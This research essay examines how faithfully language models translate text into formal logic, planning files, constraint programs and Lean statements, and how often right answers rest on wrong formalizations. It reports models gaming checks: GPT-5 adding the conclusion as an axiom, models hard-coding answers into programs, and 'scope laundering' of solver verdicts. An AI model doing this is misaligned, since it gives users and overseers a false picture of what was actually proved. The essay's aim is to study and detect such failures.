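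De Morgan's horse argument is that every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal. The usual formula for the conclusion means "for every x, if x is the head of some horse, then x is the head of some animal". Lampert and Baumgartner proposed a rival that means "for every x, if x is a horse and has a head, then x is an animal and has a head". The two formulas clearly differ in meaning, but the obvious tests do not prove it. Horses are animals by definition, so no coherent situation makes one formula true and the other false, and Brun concedes that surface rules do not distinguish them either.

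He separates them by translating another sentence, "Every head of a horse is a horse", in the same way. This sentence is false, but if "head of a horse" becomes "horse with a head", as in the rival formula, it turns into "every horse with a head is a horse", which is a truth of logic. The rival therefore works for the first sentence but not the second. A pipeline should likewise translate a phrase the same way wherever it occurs, and that translation should work everywhere. E5 would fail this check if the text included the claim that Rio can fly and the model wrote F(rio).

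### What lawyers read into a contract

The support standard guarantees that the text entails whatever the solver proves, as long as the text entails every premise and the query is faithful. The auditor does not need to check that the translation is complete. The drawback is that an empty formalization passes, since it has no premises, but returns Uncertain for every query that logic alone cannot settle.

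Deciding what a text supports is harder. Wang and colleagues studied this problem with ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs contract language with a hypothesis about it. Annotators with legal training had read the contracts as lawyers do and labelled each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Wang and colleagues relabelled a subset using the solver's definition of entailment, under which a hypothesis is neutral if it follows only with an added assumption.

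Under the strict definition, 71 labels moved from Entailment to Neutral, 18 moved from Contradiction to Neutral, and only 20 changed in any other way. In total, 22% of the 500 labels changed. Working back from the totals in the paper's table, the lawyers had labelled 210 examples as Entailment, and a third of those became Neutral. The paper's text gives the number of relabelled examples as 400, but the table's totals add up to 500, which fits the other figures. Wang and colleagues later brought the dataset to 610 by adding modified hypotheses, all entailed or contradicted, so the number of Neutral labels stayed at 295. That is 48% of 610, which matches the share they report for the largest class.

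One premise requires the recipient to use the information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The hypothesis is that the recipient shall not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. A lawyer will normally accept this inference, but a solver cannot derive it, because nothing in the premise establishes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. In *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) describe two kinds of correctness rather than calling the original labels mistakes: lawyers may draw on norms that the contract never mentions, whereas formal logic requires every norm to appear as a premise.

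The strict labels are less strict than the definition suggests. One premise covers all disclosed information, whatever the form of the disclosure or the record, but Wang and colleagues label the hypothesis that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information as Neutral, because counting speech as a form of disclosure requires an assumption. Yet they accept that a clause denying the "Recipient" any right entails a hypothesis about the "Receiving Party", which requires assuming that these are the same party. Both decisions are defensible. The definition cannot settle them because it applies to formulas, while the annotators were reading sentences and had to decide how much knowledge of English belonged to the premise.

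The two annotators gave the same label in 81.0% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between Entailment and Neutral, and a logician settled them. A system that copied one annotator would have scored about 81% against the other, so a difference of a few points between two systems may not show that one is better.

The pipeline's prompt mixed standards. It instructed the model to pick out the clauses relevant to the hypothesis, which is the relevance standard, but also to write down the assumptions usual in contracts. A model that wrote down those assumptions well would turn some Neutral cases into entailments and lose points for it. The table compares the resulting Z3 verdicts with the labels the same models assigned directly from the annotation guidelines. The figures are shares of all examples.

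| Model | Guidelines only: Neutral labelled Entailment | Guidelines only: Entailment labelled Neutral | Z3: Neutral labelled Entailment | Z3: Entailment labelled Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 4.2% | 11.3% | 27.3% |

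Without a solver, all five models assumed too much more often than too little. With Z3, all five more often assumed too little. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the solver's conservatism, meaning that it does not supply missing assumptions. That can explain only part of the reversal, because the labels are already strict and an example labeled Entailment does not depend on an assumption a lawyer would have to supply. When such an example comes out as Neutral, it is more likely that the translation lost something or failed to connect "Recipient" with "Receiving Party". With Z3, DeepSeek (45.3%) and Llama (42.1%) had lower overall accuracy than the 48% a system would get by always answering Neutral, partly because many of their programs never ran.

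In scope laundering, a model reports a verdict as the solver's although Z3 returns Neutral. The formulas may be correct, but the model brings an unstated assumption back in when it reports the result. No standard for formalizations can catch this, so the auditor has to run the solver. Wang and colleagues also found the reverse, where Z3 correctly derives an entailment or contradiction from the formulas and the model overlooks it. They call this implicit constraint blindness. It was much rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 4.4% for Claude.

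### Choosing the background and the reading

Which assumptions a formalization may make depends on the question. In Carl's example, the task is to formalize the statement that the cube of a right triangle's longest side exceeds the sum of the cubes of the other two. Describing the triangle by the equation a² + b² = c² is acceptable, though it assumes Pythagoras' theorem. If the statement to be formalized is Pythagoras' theorem itself, the same description turns it into "if a² + b² = c², then a² + b² = c²". Similarly, reading "in Tokyo" as "at the Tokyo games" would be harmless in most questions about the Olympics, but in FOLIO's Case 177 it was the step being tested.

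Wang and Gilpin propose leaving such decisions to an expert. When the solver returns Neutral, the system would compute the smallest set of extra premises that would change the verdict and ask a lawyer whether contract law or the context supplies them. For the purpose clause, the lawyer would be asked whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. This is a much better use of a lawyer's time than checking the whole formalization. However, adding the hypothesis itself as a premise is always enough to prove it, so the smallest set may be E3. To prevent this, the search would need to restrict which predicates the extra premises may use, perhaps in the way Li and colleagues restrict a model's facts.

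Ambiguity is a separate difficulty because the text supports two conflicting formalizations. "All penguins can't fly" can mean that no penguin can fly or that not every penguin can. If the rest of the Pip problem stays the same, the verdict on whether Pip can fly is False under the first reading and Uncertain under the second.

Mohammad and Sheikh allow for this by comparing a formalization with all the readings that competent mathematicians would accept, weighted by probability. A formalization is faithful to within ε if the readings it is provably equivalent to have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. This works well when one reading dominates. If readers split evenly between two readings that are not equivalent, no formalization can match more than half the probability, so the sentence has no faithful formalization for any ε below one half. It seems more sensible to accept either reading,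 record which one the model used, and treat a gold label that depends on the other reading as a defect in the dataset.

Baumgartner and Lampert go further in *Adequate Formalization*, arguing that logic cannot judge whether informal arguments are valid and can only make their structure transparent. If they are right, a pipeline's proof never certifies a text independently of someone's understanding of it. The solver is still useful, because a person can understand 19 sentences without seeing what follows from them.

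### A wrong premise outside the proof

E1 remains the hard case. In its favour, the verdict is no accident, because if the query and every premise in the proof are faithful, the text entails the verdict regardless of the other premises.

The relevance standard also fits good practice. Brun cites Quine's maxim of shallow analysis, which is to expose no more logical structure than the inquiry needs. "Jerry is faster than Tom" can be formalized as a single letter, a property of Jerry or a relation between the two, and all three are acceptable unless an argument depends on the difference. By this maxim, the predicate "NaziGermanPolitician" in the earlier FOLIO example was acceptable in itself but too shallow for a question about whether the man was German.

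One weakness of the relevance standard is that the model has to choose the relevant premises before anyone has solved the problem. A more serious one is that the standard doesn't rule out wrong formalizations when the right answer is Uncertain. In that case the text contains no proof of the query or of its negation, so none of its premises counts as relevant, and any formalization from which the solver can prove neither will pass. The standard then tests only whether the answer is right, so even an empty formalization passes for "Can Pip swim?"

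E1 also leaves a false rule in the file, where it can spoil the answer to the user's next question.

A workable audit standard, drawing on both sides, would require each formula to be logically equivalent, with no background theory, to an accepted reading of the sentence it translates. Any formula that translates no sentence should come from a list of background premises fixed before the audit. Checking sentence by sentence excludes both 1 = 1 and the added conclusion, and it classifies E1 to E5 as unfaithful. For True and False verdicts, the auditor can separately record whether the proof used a faulty formula. E1's answer is sound even though its formalization is unfaithful. In the example with 19 premises, the auditor would report both figures, 44% and 11%.

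## Counting right answers that rest on wrong formalizations

An auditor who has a standard can measure what share of a system's right answers is spurious. The earlier calculations of this share used invented values for g, the probability that an unfaithful formalization gives the right answer. To replace them with measured values, someone has to read the formalizations of problems the system got right, and few studies have done so.

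### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Run the system on problems with gold labels, and set aside every answer that did not come from the solver, such as a chain-of-thought fallback.
2. Split the remaining answers into right and wrong, and draw a random sample from each group.
3. Label each formalization faithful or unfaithful by the chosen standard, without looking at the verdict or the gold label.
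4. For each unfaithful formalization, record the kind of mistake, its source, and whether the proof uses the faulty formula.
5. Report the unfaithful share of each group with an interval.

In step 4, E1 is recorded as a reversed rule that the proof doesn't use, and E2 as a lost condition that the proof does use.

Step 3 hides the solver's verdict because someone who knows the answer is right tends to read an odd formula charitably. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also hides it in a small study of 25 rules. The annotator, one of the paper's authors, saw each rule and its formalization, and judged 21 formalizations faithful, 4 to have minor faults and none unfaithful.

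The source of the mistake matters because it isn't always the translator. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 39 steps from human-written proofs whose translations did not follow from a dataset's formal premises. In 21 cases, the person's reasoning was wrong and the translation preserved the error. Another 11 were translation errors, and the other 7 came from mistakes in the dataset's formulas.

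An auditor can estimate g by sampling both the right and the wrong answers. Suppose that a system gets 820 of 1,000 problems right, and the auditor finds 8 spurious formalizations among 100 of the right answers and 80 unfaithful ones among 100 of the 180 wrong answers. Scaling up gives about 66 spurious right answers and 144 unfaithful wrong ones, so about 210 formalizations are unfaithful and g is about 66/210, or 31%. An auditor who read only the wrong answers would miss the 66 and could not estimate their number.

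### How precise is 8 in 100?

A 95% Wilson interval contains every true share p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases audited. If p were 15%, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and the observed 8% would be 1.96 standard errors too low, so 15% is the upper end of the interval. The lower end, found in the same way, is 4.1%. With s for the observed share and z = 1.96, the two ends are

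(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the system with 820 right answers, this means between 34 and 123 of them are spurious. An auditor who read 400 right answers and found 32 spurious would get an interval of 5.7% to 11.1%, which is half as wide but takes four times the work.

The more familiar formula, s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n), fails when the auditor finds no unfaithful formalizations, because it then gives an interval from zero to zero. If the 25 rules above were a random sample, the Wilson interval for their unfaithful share would run from 0 to 13%.

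Both formulas assume independent cases, but several formalizations of one problem are not independent. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used 950 formalizations of 197 problems and trained a language model to predict which ones were equivalent to a reference formalization. One version, given only the problem and not the formalization, ranked an equivalent case above a non-equivalent one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Formalizations of the same problem evidently tend to succeed or fail together, so Singh and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole problems.

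If an auditor reads m formalizations per problem and the labels within a problem have correlation ρ, then n labels give roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five formalizations per problem and a correlation of 0.5, 500 labels are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. It's usually better to read one formalization for each of many problems.

A language model can reduce the number of formalizations experts have to read. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) proposes that experts review only the formalizations a model flags as suspicious, and reports that the model Gemma flagged only about 3% of the correct ones in FOLIO's validation set. But a low false alarm rate doesn't show how many errors the model misses, so an auditor who wants to estimate the rate of spurious answers must also sample the unflagged ones. Suppose the model flags 60 of the 820 right answers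 and experts find that 45 of those are spurious. If they also find 2 spurious answers in a sample of 100 from the 760 unflagged ones, that adds about 15, for an estimated total of 60 spurious answers, or 7.3% of the 820.

### 378 labels that a prover changed

Canoğlu and Qara provide the clearest count of right answers whose formalizations have a known defect. In their main system, the language model writes a proof in English and gives a verdict, and Prover9 checks each step against the premises it cites. The system keeps a verdict of True or False. If the verdict is Uncertain, the system formalizes the whole problem and adds the steps that passed the check. Prover9 then tries to prove the query and, if that fails, its negation. If either attempt succeeds, the system changes the verdict, so every changed verdict rests on a formal proof.

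Canoğlu and Qara ran five language models on 817 problems from four datasets. The prover changed 378 labels, after which 326 matched the gold label and 52 did not. They then used Z3 to test the premises behind each change and found 69 vacuous proofs, in which the premises contradicted each other. Of these, 41 gave a wrong label and 28 a right one, so 8.6% of the 326 right labels were right by chance.

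Of the 69 vacuous proofs, 28 (41%) gave the right answer, somewhat more than the one in three expected from random guessing among three labels. Anything can be proved from contradictory premises, and the prover tried to prove the query first. All 69 problems were therefore labeled True, which was the correct label for 28 of them.

| Gold label | Vacuous proofs | Result with the query first | Result with the negation first |
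|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28 | right | wrong |
| False | 28 | wrong | right |
| Uncertain | 13 | wrong | wrong |

Had the prover tried the negation first, it would have been right just as often, on a completely different set of problems.

The 8.6% is a minimum because Canoğlu and Qara tested all the right labels only for contradictions. A reversed rule like E1 or a lost condition like E2 would have passed that test. *FaithformBench* (2026) estimates a similar minimum for steps of mathematical reasoning, and there too a weak prover can only lower the estimate. The 8.6% also covers only problems that the language model had first answered Uncertain, so it may not apply to a pipeline that formalizes every problem.

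A pooled share hides a large difference between datasets. On ProverQA, whose hard problems have 18 premises on average, 27 of the prover's 160 right labels (17%) were lucky, compared with 1 of 166 on the other three datasets combined. An auditor should therefore report the share separately for each dataset, and also for each gold label, because all the lucky labels here were True.

### Michelle and the inclusive "or"

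In 56 of the 69 vacuous proofs, the translations of the original premises already contradicted each other. In the other 13, an added step introduced the contradiction. Several of these steps were remarks about the proof, such as "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice", which the language model turned into the negation of a logical truth.

The most easily recognized cause, present in 17 cases, is the word "or". Case E, which Canoğlu and Qara drew at random from the wrong labels on ProverQA, has 35 premises about a woman called Michelle, and the question is whether she is creative. According to one premise, people can express themselves if they either think outside the box or bring joy to adults. The program that generates ProverQA treats this "or" as exclusive, so the rule covers people who do exactly one of the two things. GPT-5 Nano wrote an inclusive "or", which also covers people who do both.

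Michelle embraces uncertainty. If she did that without thinking outside the box, she would be able to find unique solutions, which the premises rule out. So she thinks outside the box. Another premise is that she cannot express herself.

- With the inclusive "or", thinking outside the box is enough to make her able to express herself. This contradicts the premise that she isn't, so the prover can prove anything. It tries "Michelle is creative" first and returns True.
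- With the exclusive "or", the premises are consistent. Since Michelle thinks outside the box and cannot express herself, she must also bring joy to adults. Other premises imply that she inspires children. If she were creative she would do only one of these, so she is not creative, and the gold label is False.

Many readers would share GPT-5 Nano's inclusive reading, because several of the other premises add "but not both" and this one doesn't. The best reason to reject that reading is that it makes the premises contradict each other. An auditor who accepts any natural reading of a sentence in isolation would have to pass the formula, so the standard must also rule out a reading that makes the premises contradictory when another natural reading does not.

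Case E gave a wrong answer, but the same formulas could have given a right one. If the question had been whether Michelle is *not* creative, the prover would again have returned True, and True would have been the gold label. *LOGICPO* (2025), a study of training language models to translate into first-order logic, describes real cases of this kind. It examines a selection of formalizations whose result matched the gold label True. Most agreed with the reference, but some partly wrong translations of "either … or" sentences still led to the right label. The paper gives no count.

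### The price of refusing vacuous proofs

The obvious remedy is to leave the label at Uncertain whenever the premises contradict each other. Canoğlu and Qara calculate that on ProverQA this would raise the share of the prover's changes that are right from 78.4% to 96.4% (133 of 138), but lower the system's accuracy by 1.5 points.

Five models on 210 problems make 1,050 predictions. Refusing the vacuous proofs and answering Uncertain instead would lose the 27 labels that were right by luck and restore 11 correct Uncertain labels that a vacuous proof had overwritten. The remaining vacuous labels would be wrong either way, because their gold label is False. The drop is therefore 16 predictions, or 1.5%.

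A developer who tuned the system only for accuracy would therefore leave out the check. That would be a bad decision for anyone who relies on the proofs, because the 27 lost answers were unsupported.

### Looking only where the answer is wrong

Kim and colleagues looked for unfaithful formalizations but focused on cases where something had visibly gone wrong. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take three to five steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every problem three times under each condition.

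In the one-pass design, the model writes the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. Across three conditions, it chooses its own answer, is told to prove a specified answer, or is told to prove a specified answer and given a hint that a literal translation may not be enough. The two-stage design, used in Case 177, fixes the axioms and the theorem before the proof is written.

Most of the one-pass outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming among them. When the models were free to choose an answer, they chose Uncertain 27 to 43% of the time, and 94 to 98% of their True and False answers were right. When told to prove a specified answer, they often reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Specifying the answer did have some effect, though. The judge, a language model with known blind spots, classed 17 of 49 wrong answers as unfaithful when the answer was specified,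 compared with 12 of 75 when it was not.

The two-stage design produced far more trouble. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 cases out of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues dropped two of these because the problems had faulty data, and classified the other 105. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, as in E3. Another 17 added common knowledge, 13 added invented claims, and 12 produced a contradiction. Most of the affected problems had an added axiom in some runs but not in others. The runs with one took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that GPT-5 added an axiom after failing to find a proof without one. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the axioms. It made its errors in the first stage, as in Case 177.

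Kim and colleagues give no overall rate of spurious formalizations among correct answers. They sampled some correct answers but do not report how many they read or what share was unfaithful. Their main signals were a wrong True or False answer, successful proofs of both an answer and its opposite, and a change to the axioms between stages. The first cannot flag a spurious formalization, which by definition gives the right answer. The second flags one only if the model also proves the wrong answer, and the third exists only in the two-stage design. None of them would flag a one-pass formalization like E1.

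The number of unfaithful errors is a poor guide to the number of unfaithful successes. The judge found 29 unfaithful formalizations among the one-pass errors. If g, the share of unfaithful formalizations that still give the right answer, is 0.25, there are about 10 unfaithful successes. If g is 0.80, as it might be when most mistakes are harmless, there are 116 unfaithful successes.

One table in the paper's appendix lists the judge's label for every proof on the problems where a model had proved both answers. Of the 79 proofs that agreed with the gold label, the judge classed 15 (19%) as unfaithful, all of them on Multi-LogiEval. This can't be taken as a general rate, because the table includes only problems whose formalizations were inconsistent, and the models were instructed to prove a particular answer. But it shows that some proofs in this experiment reached the right answer from unfaithful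 formalizations, and that the judge could detect some of them.

### Other audits of right answers

All 950 formalizations that Singh and colleagues collected have the right verdict, but 260 of them (27%) are not logically equivalent to the reference. That is much higher than the 8.6% above, partly because Singh and colleagues tested for every difference in meaning, not just contradictions. The right verdict was also easy to reach, because the solver only had to determine whether the constraints were satisfiable, and in all 950 cases they were. The 950 are a benchmark, not a random sample of one system's output, so 27% does not measure what share of right answers are spurious in any system in use.

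The unfaithful share also depends on the standard used to judge faithfulness. Sometimes the reference omits a requirement that the text states, so a formalization that includes it counts as unfaithful even though it is the better translation. Singh and colleagues had a language model compare a sample of formalizations with the text. It accepted 45% of those that were not equivalent to the reference and rejected 3% of those that were equivalent. If these rates held for all 950, the unfaithful share would fall from 27% to about 17%. A panel of three Claude models rejected 14% of the equivalent formalizations and about half of the others, which would put the share at roughly 24%.

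A contest can reveal such cases by scoring the reasons separately from the answer. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a question-answering contest where, on logic questions, the cited premises counted as much as the answer. In the first round, the system answered 46 of 50 questions correctly but cited the wrong premises for 10 of those 46. In the second round, after the team had refined the system, it cited the wrong premises for 2 of its 47 correct answers. Citing the wrong premises isn't the same as mistranslating them, but an ordinary accuracy score would not have detected either error. It would have shown the team only a rise from 46 to 47 correct answers.

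Right answers can also come from invented facts when a system learns from final answers alone. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) examines problems that a prompted language model got wrong but Scallop, which combines neural networks with a logic program, got right. In one puzzle about family relations, Scallop extracted the false fact that Benjamin is the son of Timothy. It needed this fact to reach the right answer because its logic program was incomplete and could not derive that answer from the true facts. Across the problems examined, human annotators mostly disagreed with the facts Scallop extracted.

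### Right answers from faulty prose

Reasoning in ordinary prose has the same problem, and researchers have counted it in two ways. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measures how often a right answer does not follow from the reasoning written before it. A language model trained only on whether its final answers were correct produced 1,768 right answers in 2,000 attempts at logic problems. A theorem prover checked the statements in each of these 1,768 responses and found that in 10.6% of them, the earlier statements did not entail the final answer. For a model trained on correct proofs, the share was 2.3%. The program that extracted the statements was conservative, so it may have missed some that would have completed the argument.

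*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) instead measures how often faulty reasoning still leads to a correct answer. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning by ten language models, marking a step as unfaithful if the source text did not support it. Of the pieces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% ended in the correct answer. The figure was 47.3% for deductive problems and 51.6% for questions that required combining facts from several passages.

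The 49.5% corresponds to g, or to the 41% for vacuous proofs, not to the spurious share. Pham and colleagues chose cases on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure may not hold for typical reasoning. To convert it into a share of right answers, we would need to know how common unfaithful reasoning is. If 20% of a model's reasoning were unfaithful and 90% of the faithful reasoning ended correctly, 12% of the right answers would rest on an unfaithful step. If 60% were unfaithful, the share would be 45%.

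## Planning, optimization and formal mathematics

An unfaithful formalization is less likely to produce the right answer by luck when the answer is a plan, a schedule or a proof than when it is one of three labels. The form of the answer also determines how much a person can check without trusting the formalization. For example, anyone can try out a plan to see whether it works, but that doesn't show whether a shorter plan exists.

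### Plans made for a different problem

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Many planners read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions and, for each one, its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end.

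Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, tested whether language models can write the problem file from an English description. Their benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions of tasks, such as stacking blocks, with reference files. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% were solvable by a planner, but only 24.8% described the right problem. If every correct file was solvable, nearly three-quarters of the solvable files were wrong. Earlier studies had counted a file as a success if a planner could solve it, but Zuo and colleagues object that such a file may have nothing to do with the user's request. In the extreme case, the goal already holds at the start and the plan is empty.

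Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, gave 13,203 of these descriptions to 20 models. The most accurate, Llama-3.1-405B, described the right problem about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini wrote the largest share of grammatical files but one of the smallest shares of correct ones, so ranking the models by execution rate would have been badly misleading. Llama scored about a third on problems with up to 50 actions but only 11% on longer ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

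None of these percentages measures how often a plan from a wrong file works anyway. Suppose Pip and a pebble are on the beach, and the task is to get both to the nest. Pip can walk between the two places, pick up the pebble if they are in the same place, and put it down. The obvious plan is to pick up the pebble, walk to the nest and put it down. The table shows the effects of four mistakes in the PDDL files.

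| Mistake | Shortest plan | Does it work for the real task? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal mentions the pebble but not Pip | Pick up, walk, put down | Yes |
| Pip can put the pebble down only at the nest | Pick up, walk, put down | Yes |
| The pebble starts at the nest | Walk | No |
| Pip can pick up the pebble from anywhere | Pick up, walk, put down | Yes |
| | or: Walk, pick up, put down | No |

The last mistake resembles E4, where the verdict depended on which proof the pipeline attempted first. Here, two plans are equally short, and the result depends on which one the planner happens to return.

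Some mistakes can never spoil a plan. In the basic fragment of PDDL that *Planetarium* uses, preconditions and goals require facts to be true, never false. A plan found from the files is then certain to work if the files are wrong only in a pessimistic direction:

- They list no starting fact that is really false, though they may leave out true ones.
- Their goal includes everything in the real goal.
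- Their actions have at least the real preconditions, make nothing extra true, and make false at least everything that the real actions do.

The reason is that every fact that is true according to the files at some point in the plan really is true at that point. This holds at the start, and each action preserves it, because the real action adds everything the written one adds and removes nothing that the written one keeps. Each action's preconditions are therefore met when it is carried out, and the goal is met at the end. The restriction that Pip can put the pebble down only at the nest is pessimistic in this sense. With pessimistic files, however, the planner may find a needlessly long plan or none at all.

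The goal that leaves out Pip is optimistic. The plan works only because carrying the pebble to the nest happens to take Pip there too. If the real task were to deliver the pebble and return to the beach, a goal that mentioned only the pebble would produce the same plan, which would fail.

An auditor with reference files can test for this by running each plan in the reference problem. Vyas and colleagues used the program VAL to check plans against PDDL files, though language models wrote those plans directly. For GPT-4o on *Planetarium*, the share of working plans would be between 24.8%, if only the correct files produced them, and 94.4%, if every solvable file did. This share is the planning equivalent of answer accuracy, and any excess over 24.8% is spurious because it comes from incorrect files.

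### When a missing limit doesn't matter

An optimization problem asks for the best choice within given limits. Suppose that a workshop makes x units of one product and y of another, earns 3x + 2y, and has three limits:

- x + y ≤ 4
- x ≤ 3
- y ≤ 5

The best choice is x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11. No choice earns more, because 3x + 2y equals 2(x + y) + x, which is at most 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. This proof uses the first two limits but not the third, y ≤ 5. If a language model omits the third limit, the solver returns the same choice, value and proof, so the omission is as harmless here as the reversed rule in E1.

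If the third limit is y ≤ 0.5, the workshop can earn at most 10, with x = 3 and y = 0.5. The model without the limit still returns 11, from a plan the workshop can't carry out. For any limit y ≤ b with b between 0 and 5, the true optimum is 11 if b is at least 1 and 9 + 2b otherwise. A benchmark would never expose the omission if all its problems had limits too loose to change the optimum.

A missing limit either raises the computed maximum or leaves it unchanged. If the solver's choice satisfies the missing limit anyway, it is also the best choice in the true problem, because every choice permitted there was available to the solver. An invented limit can instead lower the computed maximum. The solver's choice is then workable, but a better one may exist. If the model had invented y ≤ 0.5, the workshop would earn 10 without knowing it could have earned 11.

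A solver can also return the right optimal value with the wrong choice of x and y. Suppose the model swaps the two products in the earnings formula and in the second limit, so that it maximizes 2x + 3y with x + y ≤ 4, y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 5. The solver returns 11, with x = 1 and y = 3. A benchmark that records only the optimal value would mark this as correct, but a workshop that followed this choice would earn 9. Calculating the choice's earnings in the true problem catches this error, but still doesn't catch the missing y ≤ 5.

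### Programs with the answer written in

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on problems that have constraints but nothing to optimize. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds: calendar scheduling, meeting planning, trip planning and logic-grid puzzles. The models either solved the problems directly or wrote programs to solve them, in ordinary Python or for Z3. For the three scheduling and planning tasks, Amonkar and colleagues wrote out every constraint by hand and accepted any solution that met them all.

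Reasoning models did worse writing a program than solving the problem directly in 12 of 16 pairings of model and problem type, and other models did worse in 4 of 8. That makes 16 of 24 pairings, although the paper's abstract gives 15. Python programs scored better than Z3 programs in 15 of the 24. This is awkward for anyone who wants a guarantee, because in Python the model has to write the search as well as the constraints, and the search may be wrong too.

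Most of the mistakes in the 80 failed programs examined were misstated constraints, such as an end time that should have been a start time. The models could revise a program up to five times, but only after an error message or a report that no solution existed. A program that produced a wrong schedule triggered neither, so the model was not prompted to fix it. These mistakes were found because the schedules broke a constraint. The answer would still have been right if the same mistake had involved a meeting that clashed with nothing.

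They also labelled 160 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote before their programs. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code. In the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself. Sometimes it still wrote a genuine program, but sometimes it put its own answer into the program and left out the constraints and the search. DeepSeek-R1 did this with an entire itinerary in one trip-planning problem.

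A program of this kind is E3 in another language, since it encodes the model's conclusion instead of the problem. It gets full credit if the itinerary meets the constraints. That is reasonable for someone planning one trip, because the itinerary works however it was produced. But the program is no use once a date changes, just as a program that only prints "x = 3, y = 1" still prints it after the workshop's limit drops to 0.5. A hard-coded claim that a choice is the best one, or that no solution exists, is worse because a user can't confirm it by trying something out, so it is only as reliable as the model's informal reasoning.

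### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

In formal mathematics, the answer is a proof, and a program can check every step. However, the check doesn't show whether the formal statement being proved is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and no proof of it will compile.

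This misstatement is relatively harmless because anyone who tries to prove it will fail and may discover why. If the line required n = 3 rather than n ≥ 3, and required a, b and c to be positive, it would be true and much easier to prove than Fermat's theorem, and the proof would compile. The direction of the error matters here as it does in planning. A proof of the formal statement is good enough if that statement entails the intended one, but if it is weaker, the proof may establish far less than the intended theorem.

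An error of the second kind caused a brief sensation in November 2025. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Nguyễn (2025) shared the news that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved one of Paul Erdős's open problems in Lean "all by itself". Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first needed to confirm that the formal statement was right. The Lean version was in fact weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*).

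Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe similar mistakes in other Erdős problems, drawing on a project in which Boris Alexeev used ChatGPT to explain proofs and Aristotle to formalize them. The statement of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis. They conclude that AI provers are also good at detecting misstatements. This is true of errors that make a problem false or suspiciously easy, but not of errors that turn a hard problem into a slightly different hard problem.

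Sometimes the formal code doesn't include the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so the mistake would be the reader's if they assumed that Lean had checked the result in the title because the paper came with Lean code.

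### Defects in the benchmarks

The same errors occur in benchmarks for comparing AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks, some in several versions, and got 4,833 warnings. Most warnings point to a possible trap rather than a proven error. For example, in Lean 2/0 is 0, and on the natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. A statement that doesn't exclude such cases may mean something unintended.

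In 398 cases, the checks found something more definite, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Half of these, 199, came from one benchmark, ProverBench, and concerned axioms or unproved placeholders. A placeholder lets Lean accept a theorem provisionally, but it also lets later proofs cite that theorem. A prover could then "prove" the theorem by citing it, which is the same trick as in E3, except that here the benchmark supplied the conclusion. The counts include each version of a problem separately, so 398 out of about 10,000 isn't an error rate for any benchmark.

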